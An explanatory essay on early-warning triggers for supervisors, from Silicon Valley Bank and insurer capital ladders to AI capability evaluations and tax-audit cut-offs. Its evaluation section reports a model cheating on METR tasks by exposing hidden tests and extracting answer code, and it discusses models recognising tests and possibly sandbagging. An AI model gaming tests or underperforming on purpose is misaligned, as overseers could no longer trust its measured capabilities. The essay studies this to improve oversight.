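Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022 and failed on 10 March 2023. Its holding company then had a common equity ratio, the strictest of the main capital measures, of 12%, above the average for banks of its size according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Under the rules in force since 2015, a bank needs 6.5% on that measure to count as well capitalised, so no capital trigger was close to being reached.

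SVB had put much of its deposit money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. The bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022, but SVB had classified most of them as "held to maturity". Accounting rules let a bank record such bonds at roughly what it paid for them, because it will get the full amount back if it waits.

The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) shows that SVB reported $15.5 billion of equity at the end of 2022, about 7.4% of its assets, and had $15.2 billion of unrecorded losses on held-to-maturity bonds. If the bank had counted those losses, and ignoring tax, it would have had about $0.3 billion of equity left. That is less than 0.2% of its assets, below the 2% threshold for a critically undercapitalised bank.

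One argument for leaving those losses out is that a bank that pays little on its deposits gains from higher rates, and this gain isn't in the accounts either. But the gain disappears if the depositors leave. More than 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. On 8 March the holding company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion of capital. The next day customers asked for $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion were waiting on the morning of the 10th, when the state regulator closed the bank.

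Examiners had been raising problems with Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) risk management and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash at short notice) since 2018. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how it tested and planned for sudden withdrawals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report in June 2022 listed SVB's parent among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to core capital. The banks ranked above it were all smaller.

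This led to little action. In May 2022 the San Francisco Fed gave SVB seven more months to deal with a November 2021 matter labelled as requiring immediate attention, American Banker reported. In July the Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action, but had not finished it when the bank failed. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

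### Would another trigger have caught it?

GAO argued in a 2024 report that triggers based on factors other than capital would have led to earlier action, and recommended that Congress consider requiring them. That argument depends heavily on which triggers Congress would have chosen.

The indicators from GAO's 2011 study would probably not have flagged SVB's problems. The bank was well capitalised and reported record earnings in 2021. Its bonds were mostly safe from default, so they would not have shown up as bad loans. GAO's measure of concentration covered lending, but SVB's concentrations were in its bonds and its customers. The 2011 model also counted a large stock of securities as a sign of safety, because a bank can usually sell them to raise cash. SVB's huge bond portfolio would therefore probably have improved its score.

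A trigger based on examiners' ratings would not have done much better. The examiners gave SVB's liquidity the top rating of 1 in three successive examinations, the last reported in May 2021, and lowered it only to 2 in August 2022. They also lowered the overall rating to 3 that month, in an assessment begun eleven months earlier.

Several other indicators would have flagged SVB. Its assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33% at 19 comparable banks, and its uninsured deposits and unrealised losses were also extreme. But these indicators are much easier to pick now than they would have been in 2011. FDIC officials made this point to GAO, warning that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. They also worried that the public might see explicit triggers as restrictions on lending, though they expected the cost of adding them to be low.

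The FDIC has since tried what is in effect a trigger based on how long a known problem has gone unfixed, which doesn't require anyone to guess the right ratio. Under guidance from August 2023, its examiners must consider enforcement action if a serious concern is still uncorrected, or has come back, at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who prefers not to escalate must justify this in writing to regional management.

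Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, with a common equity ratio of 10%. The FDIC had made recommendations about its liquidity in 2018 that were still open when it failed, but took no enforcement action until the day before the failure. Under the new guidance, examiners would have had to consider acting as early as 2019. They might still have decided against it, which is why GAO welcomed the FDIC's plan to require escalation rather than just consideration.

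The Federal Reserve has moved more slowly. Its examiners weigh ten factors, including the number and seriousness of open concerns, but nothing specifies how many concerns are too many. SVB had about three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. Officials defended the lack of a set limit, saying that firmer criteria could limit examiners' judgement when new risks appear. In a follow-up, GAO (2024) found that the lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may also have contributed to the delay at SVB.

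GAO then recommended that the Federal Reserve consider issuing such standards and finish an early-intervention rule it had proposed in 2012, according to regreport.info's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). GAO reports that Congress had not acted on the recommendation about new triggers as of February 2026. In August 2026, three and a half years after SVB failed, Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their escalation procedures.

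### Insurers: a ladder that missed most failures

US states supervise insurers, and in the early 1990s their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, drew up a similar system called risk-based capital. A formula calculates how much capital an insurer needs given the risks in its investments and policies. Under the model law, supervisors then compare the insurer's actual capital with a benchmark called the authorised control level.

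| Capital as a share of the benchmark | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| 150% to 200% | The insurer must explain the causes and submit a plan to fix them |
| 100% to 150% | The regulator must also examine the insurer and order corrections |
| 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator generally must take control |

This ladder starts with an explanation and ends with a compulsory takeover, so it contains both a trigger and a limit. It also has a trend test, which partly makes up for capital being a slow indicator. A property insurer with a ratio between 200% and 300% must still submit a plan if its claims and expenses exceed 120% of its premiums, since losses on that scale will soon reduce its capital.

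The model law forbids insurers and their agents to advertise the ratio. The commissioners meant the ratio to identify weak companies, not to rank healthy ones, and an insurer at 600% isn't necessarily safer than one at 450%. The underlying figures still appear in public filings, so the ban mainly stops insurers from using the ratio to sell policies.

Cummins, Harrington and Klein (1995) calculated the ratio for property and liability insurers in the years before the system took effect. Fewer than half of those that later failed had ratios low enough to require any action. Gaming can't explain these misses, because insurers did not yet have a reason to manage their ratios. The formula was not very good at finding weak companies, and it became more accurate when the researchers reweighted its parts and took account of an insurer's size and type of ownership.

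Grace, Harrington and Klein (1998) then compared the ratio with FAST, a scoring system the commissioners already used to decide which insurers to review first. FAST combined many financial ratios and identified weak insurers better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ratio, because a false alarm from FAST wastes some analysts' time, while one at the bottom of the ladder leads a regulator to seize a sound company. Regulators therefore have good reason to set the ladder's thresholds cautiously. The commissioners used the more sensitive system to direct their attention and the cruder ratio to justify compulsory action, which seems sensible provided that somebody acts on the FAST scores.

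### Europe: a duty to investigate and decide

The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 lets supervisors intervene early when a bank is breaking its capital or liquidity requirements or is likely to do so soon. Supervisors can, for instance, replace managers, but the directive doesn't dictate which action they take. It mentions capital within 1.5 percentage points of the requirement as a possible trigger. Under that trigger, a bank that must hold 10% would come under review at 11.5%.

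The European Banking Authority's 2015 guidelines based triggers mainly on supervisors' own ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 4 for a bank that is still viable. An overall score of 4 is a trigger, and so is an overall 3 combined with a 4 in an area such as governance or liquidity. Sharp changes in financial indicators and major events, such as a large fraud, can also be triggers. When a trigger is met, the supervisor has to investigate, either intervene or decide not to, and record its reasons.

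This fits the American evidence better than another compulsory ratio would, because the usual problem there was that nobody had to make a decision. Its obvious weakness is that the same officials assign the ratings, and a supervisor who is reluctant to act may also be reluctant to downgrade, as the eleven months at SVB suggest. The European Commission proposed in 2023 to rewrite the conditions for early intervention, partly because they overlapped with supervisors' ordinary powers. Negotiators agreed on the wider reform in June 2025.

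### A formula that guides the whole banking system

All these triggers apply to one firm at a time, whereas the countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III rules that international regulators agreed in 2010, applies to a whole country. Authorities raise banks' capital requirements when lending is booming and lower them when losses arrive, so that banks can absorb the losses and keep lending.

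The guide to when is the credit-to-GDP gap. Total lending to households and companies, as a percentage of GDP, is compared with its own long-run trend:

gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − trend

The trend comes from a statistical smoothing method, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, that uses only data available at the time. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the suggestion is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between, it rises in a straight line:

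buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A country with credit at 166% of GDP and a trend of 160% has a gap of 6 points, which gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital. The authority can choose a different figure but has to explain its decision publicly.

The gap has well-known errors. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend is hard to estimate at the end of a series, and regulators always need the latest estimate. The credit-to-GDP ratio also rises when GDP falls, so the formula can recommend a higher buffer in a recession. A long boom gradually raises the trend, so credit can stay far below it for years after a crash, and the gap will not show a new build-up during that time.

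Authorities limited their reliance on the credit-to-GDP gap. The Bank of England, for example, aims for a countercyclical capital buffer of 2% even in normal conditions, so that it can release the buffer in a downturn without having to spot the boom first.

### A Capability Surge Index for AI

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes applying this arrangement to AI, starting with the systems developers use inside their own companies. The "buffers" would be controls rather than money, such as cutting a model off from networks, limiting its tools, slowing its deployment or requiring independent tests. These controls would tighten when capabilities surge across the industry and relax in calmer periods.

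The guide would be a Capability Surge Index. It starts from a score for each model called effective compute-at-risk:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Mehta's example is an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.15, it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because its developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the regulator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25, which doubles the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The incomplete disclosure therefore moves the agent above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

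The index is the recent rate of change in the total score of the most important developers. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds announced in advance, and how quickly scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising. As with the credit gap, officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it. Mehta gives no formula for turning the index into a level of control.

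Mehta acknowledges that the analogy fails in several ways. No accounting identity lets an auditor check an AI capability, and no market continuously prices a developer's risk. Capabilities can change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous system that is already spreading.

The score has another problem. Because autonomy is measured relative to the industry's leader, an advance that all developers make together leaves the score unchanged, though this is exactly the kind of surge the index is supposed to detect. The score could even fall if only the leader advances. Suppose three developers have models with equal compute and reach, and autonomy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 2.6. If the leader's model becomes twice as autonomous, the leader still scores 1 but the others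 drop to 0.4 each, so the total falls by 31%, to 1.8. The two faster signals might catch the surge, but detection would then depend on them rather than on the score. A fixed scale for autonomy would avoid the problem, if people could agree on one.

Relaxing the controls is also harder to justify than releasing a bank's buffer. A bank uses its extra capital to absorb losses when the boom ends. When AI progress slows, existing models remain as capable as before, so the slowdown alone is not a reason to supervise them less. Mehta argues for relaxing the controls partly on political grounds, because rules that only tighten may not survive a change of government. That may be right, but it's a reason to review the controls regularly rather than to tie them to the speed of progress.

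The duty to respond in public carries over to AI much better. It would be useful even with a mediocre index, as it has been with the credit gap. It also addresses the failure at SVB, where officials had the warning but no deadline for deciding how to respond. AI supervisors would still need developers to report figures in a common form. Mehta notes that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how banks' risks were connected, and that the equivalent measurements for AI don't yet exist.

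## Why is dangerous AI capability hard to measure, and where should the line then be set?

Bank capital failed as a trigger mainly because it fell late. Tests of an AI model's abilities have more varied faults. Their results are noisy and depend on how testers score them and what software the testers connect to the model. The tests may also miss abilities the model has. Even the hardest tasks may be too easy, and success in a test may not translate into harm in the real world.

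A supervisor who has to set a trigger anyway must first choose a danger point, the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. The trigger could equal the danger point if tests were exact, but in practice:

test result = true level − bias + random error

The bias is the average amount by which the test understates models' capabilities, and it is negative if the test overstates them. The random error varies from one measurement to the next. Both affect how far the trigger should be from the danger point.

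### Noise

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes probably the best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it work through many steps, attempt each task six times. Finally it fits a curve of roughly this form:

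chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half. A model with a 12-hour horizon should therefore complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it will usually finish them several times faster than a person would.

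*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimates have since become much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. A trigger at 24 hours would fall inside both intervals, so neither result could establish whether the model had crossed it.

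Some of this uncertainty comes from estimating how long people take to do the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often has to guess how long those would take people. Giving the model more attempts doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that changing the set of tasks had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty intervals, but they move many results in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

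### Scoring

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, often cheated. In one task, it included code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
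| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting stolen answers as software engineering makes the figure too high, although a supervisor who worries about cyberattacks would want to know that the model can steal them. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for this method extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

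METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That conclusion may well be correct, but a supervisor who reasons this way would be slow to notice a model that departs from the trend.

### Test set-up

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the tasks and carries out the model's moves. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments that test how efficiently a model learns new skills, though not a dangerous ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9%. If a trigger were set at 80%, the model would reach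 it only with the specialised harness.

The neutral harness is better for comparing developers. For a trigger, the best result that a developer or a determined attacker could realistically get is more relevant, since neither has to use the neutral harness. By that standard, the harness understated Astra's score by 37 points.

### Results that come out too low

Weak elicitation, with poor tools or too little time, has the same effect. METR tries to prevent this by choosing the agent software on a small separate set of tasks and fixing spurious failures before the main test. It also checks afterwards that the model had a large enough token budget. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided a set-up guide for its own agent software and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Still, people who have months to work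 with a model may find abilities that testers missed.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety report on the later GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Scores on some of the biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. But that worry is mostly general, and a small fall could easily be chance. Awareness probably distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test has an obvious reason to behave well but would need some other reason to hide an ability.

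Repeating a test reduces noise but not bias. If the tools are too weak to bring out an ability, the average of a hundred runs will still understate it.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR has to include tasks that a model can't do as well as tasks that it can, because the failures put an upper bound on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which made its upper bound difficult to set, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

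On the curve above, if b is 1 and the longest tasks take a person 20 hours, a model with a 200-hour horizon should complete about 91% of those tasks, and one with a 2,000-hour horizon about 99%. Telling these models apart would require many 20-hour tasks, but long tasks are the scarcest. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

That November, METR published results from a harder suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand,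 but if it's right, frontier models will be able to finish tasks that take a working month in a little over seven months. Timing ten people on one such task would take around 1,600 hours of expert work.

A trigger tied to one test suite will go out of date. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers plan to change both the threshold value and the measure itself when necessary.

### From a test score to harm

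Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike many kinds of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR acknowledges, including that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents and that few punish mistakes. The November suite includes work that needs more judgement, and the models did worse on that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

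OpenAI has measured agents on tasks closer to real work. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the leading models can do a week's work about half the time, so the horizon at OpenAI seems to be more than ten times shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which requires 80% success instead of 50%, finds an even larger gap. It puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert in that exact area might be up to ten times faster.

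Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten human survival. That seems too strong, because success on OpenAI's real tasks that take two to four hours also doubled from 23% between March and October. The benchmark probably overstates how much real work a model can do while still showing that models are improving quickly.

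An average score can also hide a dangerous capability, because a model could be mediocre overall and still excel at the one thing a supervisor fears. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial, the nearest thing to a direct measurement for biological weapons. The trial gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks. Pooling these gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement,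 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success.

The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist yet. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A working week is roughly 17 times as long, though the two figures come from different test suites and measure software tasks, not biology. The trial measured something much closer to harm than a benchmark does, but its result was imprecise and soon out of date.

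### How the errors combine

Suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 100. Repeated runs of the test vary by a standard error of 5, the choice of scoring rule adds another 5 and the choice of set-up 7. If these errors are independent, their squares add up:

total error = √(5² + 5² + 7²) ≈ 10

Running the test thousands of times would remove the first 5 but reduce the total only to 8.6. A published interval often covers only the variation between runs and tasks. A supervisor who relied on such an interval here would think the test was twice as precise as it is.

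Weak elicitation makes a test result understate what a model can do, while unrealistically tidy tasks make it overstate how well the model would do real work. These biases add together, so they can offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size and cancel out.

### Where to put the trigger

Suppose F is the cost of a false alarm, in which the supervisor examines a harmless model, and M is the cost of missing a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that a model is past the danger point, given its test result. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of p × M, and examining it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The supervisor should therefore examine the model when

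p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%. At that point, 20 out of every 21 models examined would be harmless, and examining them all would still be worthwhile.

To turn this into a test score, assume for now that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the supervisor knows nothing about the model apart from its result. A normal distribution has 4.8% of its area more than 1.67 standard errors above the mean, so

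trigger = danger point − bias − 1.67 × standard error

For a danger point of 50, this gives 41.7 if the standard error is 5 and 33.3 if it is 10. The table also includes cases with a known bias and different costs.

| Relative costs | Known bias | Standard error 5 | Standard error 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A miss costs 20 times as much | None | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| A miss costs 20 times as much | Test reads 10 too low | 31.7 | 23.3 |
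| Equal | None | 50 | 50 |
| Equal | Test reads 10 too low | 40 | 40 |
| A false alarm costs 4 times as much | None | 54.2 | 58.4 |

The rows with equal losses could describe a ban. Blocking a harmless model deprives its developer of revenue and its users of a useful product, which is a far greater loss than an examination causes. If that loss were as large as the loss from a miss, the line would be at 50 however noisy the test was. If it were four times as large, the line would be above the danger point, and a noisier test would move it further up.

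Uncertainty about a model's capabilities lowers the threshold for scrutiny but can raise the one for prohibition, so a regulator who uses a single threshold for both will get at least one of them wrong. American insurance regulators already use separate thresholds, and ask an insurer for an explanation long before they have to seize the company.

The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Raising it to 100 would lower the trigger only from 41.7 to 38.4, whereas keeping it at 20 and doubling the standard error from 5 to 10 would lower the trigger to 33.3. A supervisor might therefore gain more from making the tests more precise than from arguing about exactly how bad a disaster would be.

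The formula also assumes that an examination always reveals a dangerous model and prevents the harm. If examinations succeeded only half the time, the required probability would rise to about 9%. With a standard error of 5, the trigger would then be 43.3. The formula also treats every miss as equally harmful, however far past the danger point the model is.

Anthropic, for example, has drawn a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. That means AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 or 1.8 times, slightly below the line.

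METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. If this is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, and AI's contribution is equally uncertain, the formula gives a trigger of about 1.3, well below the estimate. The 90% is a guess, because *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the range as values that METR "would not be surprised by". With a 95% interval, the trigger would be 1.4.

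### How common dangerous models are

A supervisor usually also knows what similar models can do. If dangerous models are rare, a high score is more likely to be a lucky result from a weaker model.

Suppose the true levels of new models are spread around an average of 30 with a standard deviation of 10. Only about 2% of them are above 50. If the test's standard error is also 10, the best estimate of a model's level is halfway between its score and 30, with a remaining error of 7.1. The supervisor should examine the model when this estimate is above 50 − 1.67 × 7.1, or 38.2, which means a score above 46.4. Without the information about other models, the trigger was a score of 33.3.

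If the average rises to 45, so that 31% of new models are above 50, the same calculation puts the trigger at 31.4. The trigger has fallen by 15 points, even though the danger point and the test are unchanged, because a typical model is now closer to being dangerous. A regulator that keeps the trigger fixed while models improve will therefore miss cases it should examine.

### Growth between tests

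As *Frontier AI Auditing* warns, an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, so findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

If time horizons double every four months and a supervisor tests a developer's best model every six months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8, between tests. With Faisal's figure of 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold. The allowance is mainly for the developer's next models, including those it uses only internally, because a finished model doesn't improve this fast by itself, though better tools can help it.

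Suppose the danger point is a horizon of 50 hours. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.48 on a logarithmic scale. With that much error, and if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger has to be the danger point divided by 2.2, or 22.6 hours. Allowing for six months of growth means dividing again by 2.8, which lowers the trigger to 8 hours. With monthly tests, the divisor for growth is only 1.2, and the trigger could be 19 hours.

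METR's older suite could still measure an 8-hour horizon, whereas 50 hours was far outside its reliable range. But Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so leading models have already passed an 8-hour trigger. It would no longer help a supervisor choose which of them to examine, so the supervisor would have to examine them all, test more often or find a more precise measure.

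### Work for the supervisor

If five of 100 models are dangerous, and the trigger catches 95% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones, it flags on average 4.75 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. About 24 models need a closer look, and one in five of those is dangerous.

If a miss still costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the 19 false alarms cost 19F and the expected 0.25 missed models cost 5F, for a total of 24F. Examining no models would cost 100F. The trigger is therefore well worth having if the supervisor has enough staff for 24 examinations.

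The same trigger would be a bad basis for a ban. If blocking a harmless model does as much harm as missing a dangerous one, banning all the flagged models does 19.25F of harm, while banning none does 5F.

These results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only one of the 100 models were dangerous, about 21 would trip the trigger and 4.6% of those would be dangerous. That is just below the 4.8% needed to make an examination worthwhile, so the supervisor would do better with a stricter trigger or a more accurate test.

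### What economists learned from currency crises

All these detection rates are invented, but economists who study financial crises can estimate such rates from past crises. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart examined 76 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They tracked monthly indicators, such as exports and foreign currency reserves, and recorded a signal whenever one crossed a threshold. They counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months.

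They judged each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = share of calm months with a false signal / share of pre-crisis months with a correct signal

An indicator that gives signals at random has a ratio of about 1, and lower is better. Their best indicator, an overvalued exchange rate, had a ratio of 0.19. The invented AI trigger's ratio is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. The odds of danger after a signal are the odds before it divided by this ratio. With five dangerous models to 95 harmless ones, the odds after a signal are one to four, which matches the one in five found above.

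Kaminsky and colleagues chose each threshold to make this ratio as low as possible, which isn't always wise. A stricter AI trigger that caught 20% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones would have a lower ratio, 0.10. But it would miss four of the five dangerous models, and losses in the example above would be about 82F, compared with 24F. Later economists, including Alessi and Detken (2011), therefore weighed missed crises and false alarms according to how much policymakers mind each. This research helped regulators choose the credit-to-GDP gap as the guide for setting banks' extra capital.

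AI supervisors don't have dozens of past disasters from which to estimate their error rates. They could instead check, for example, how often a long examination confirms the result of a quick test. They would also have to examine some models below the trigger, much as the UK pensions regulator sampled plans that had not met any of its triggers.

### Errors that no cut-off can fix

Moving the trigger doesn't help if the indicator is unrelated to the danger. If dangerous models score no differently from harmless ones, a high score doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. Whatever the scores, the supervisor should examine every model if five in 100 are dangerous and none if four in 100 are, because examination is worthwhile only when that probability is above 4.8%.

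The supervisor also has to know the size of the error to use the formula. If they know only that the standard error is between 5 and 20, the trigger for a danger point of 50 could be anywhere from 41.7 down to 16.6.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of this. Suppose again that the danger point is a horizon of 50 hours. If METR counts cheating as failure, the 95% interval ends at 40 hours, so the chance that the model is past 50 hours is below 2.5% and no closer look is needed. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, and the model is more likely than not past the danger point. Standard errors don't account for this difference because it comes from the choice of how to score cheating.

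A supervisor can still reach a decision by estimating how likely each scoring method is to be right. Even a one-in-ten chance that METR should have discarded the attempts is enough to raise the overall probability above 4.8% and justify an examination, but not nearly enough to justify a ban.

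## Do published triggers turn into targets?

The calculations above treat a model's test score as fixed, but a developer that knows where the trigger is may be able to change the score. Pension trustees were similarly tempted to adjust their recovery plans to avoid the ten-year trigger, but it was impossible to tell from the published figures how many did. The evidence from tax is better, because millions of people file returns and some governments have told them exactly what triggers an audit.

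### What a known line does to taxpayers

Suppose a tax authority announces that it will audit everyone who reports an income below a threshold and nobody else. *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) analyzes how taxpayers would respond.

In an invented example, the line is $40,000 and the tax is 25% of income. Audits always reveal a person's true income, and anyone who has understated it pays the missing tax plus a fine of half that amount.

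A dentist who earns $70,000 owes $17,500 in tax. If she reports $40,000, she pays $10,000 and the authority doesn't audit her. If she reports $39,000, it audits her and she pays $21,375. So she reports $40,000.

A driver who earns $30,000 and knows that the authority will audit him does best by reporting his true income and paying the $7,500 he owes. If he reports $20,000, the fine raises his bill to $8,750. If he reports $40,000 to avoid the audit, he pays $10,000.

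The authority therefore audits the honest driver and never the dentist who cheats. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article in Caltech's magazine about this research, explains that these audits seem pointless but must continue, because without them the dentist could report far less than $40,000.

Reinganum and Wilde found that a cut-off of this kind can always do at least as well as auditing returns at random. The authority can also choose how much cheating to tolerate. With a cut-off at $70,000, the dentist would have to tell the truth, but the authority would have to audit everyone who earns less than she does.

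The example so far leaves out the burden of an audit on an honest taxpayer. A baker who earns $38,000 owes $9,500, but he could avoid the audit by reporting $40,000 and paying an extra $500. If the audit would cost him more than $500 in accountant's fees and lost time, he is better off overstating his income, and the $40,000 line becomes a target even though he has nothing to hide.

### Italy published its line

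Italy ran a similar scheme, the Sector Studies, for small firms and the self-employed. Each firm entered details of its business into official software, which calculated its "presumed revenue", the amount a firm like it ought to have. A firm that declared at least this amount was exempt from audits under the scheme. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, analysed more than 26 million Sector Study files from 2007 to 2016.

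Many firms declared exactly their presumed revenue. To judge whether publishing this line had helped, the two economists used a model to estimate what firms would have declared without knowing it. They based the estimate on the smooth part of the distribution above the line and on differences in bunching between places, sectors and sizes of firm. In the model, publication raised average declared revenue by 6.3–7.7%. Some firms declared less than they would have under a secret rule, because they knew they were safe, but the increases from firms that moved up to the line more than offset these reductions.

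An Italian reform provides a check that relies less on the model. From 2011, the government gave firms at or above the line more protection and promised more attention to those below it, first in some sectors and later in others. Firms on both sides moved closer to the line, and average reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years.

The Italian government wanted this bunching because it taxes firms on the numbers they declare. It had also made the line fairly hard to game. Each firm had its own line and learned it only after the year had ended, so it couldn't cut its real sales to match it. A firm that claimed higher costs to reduce its taxable profit also raised its presumed revenue.

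Companies in Spain expect stricter enforcement if they report revenue above €6 million, because a special unit monitors large taxpayers. Di Gregorio and Paradisi note that such units lead firms to report less to escape the extra monitoring.

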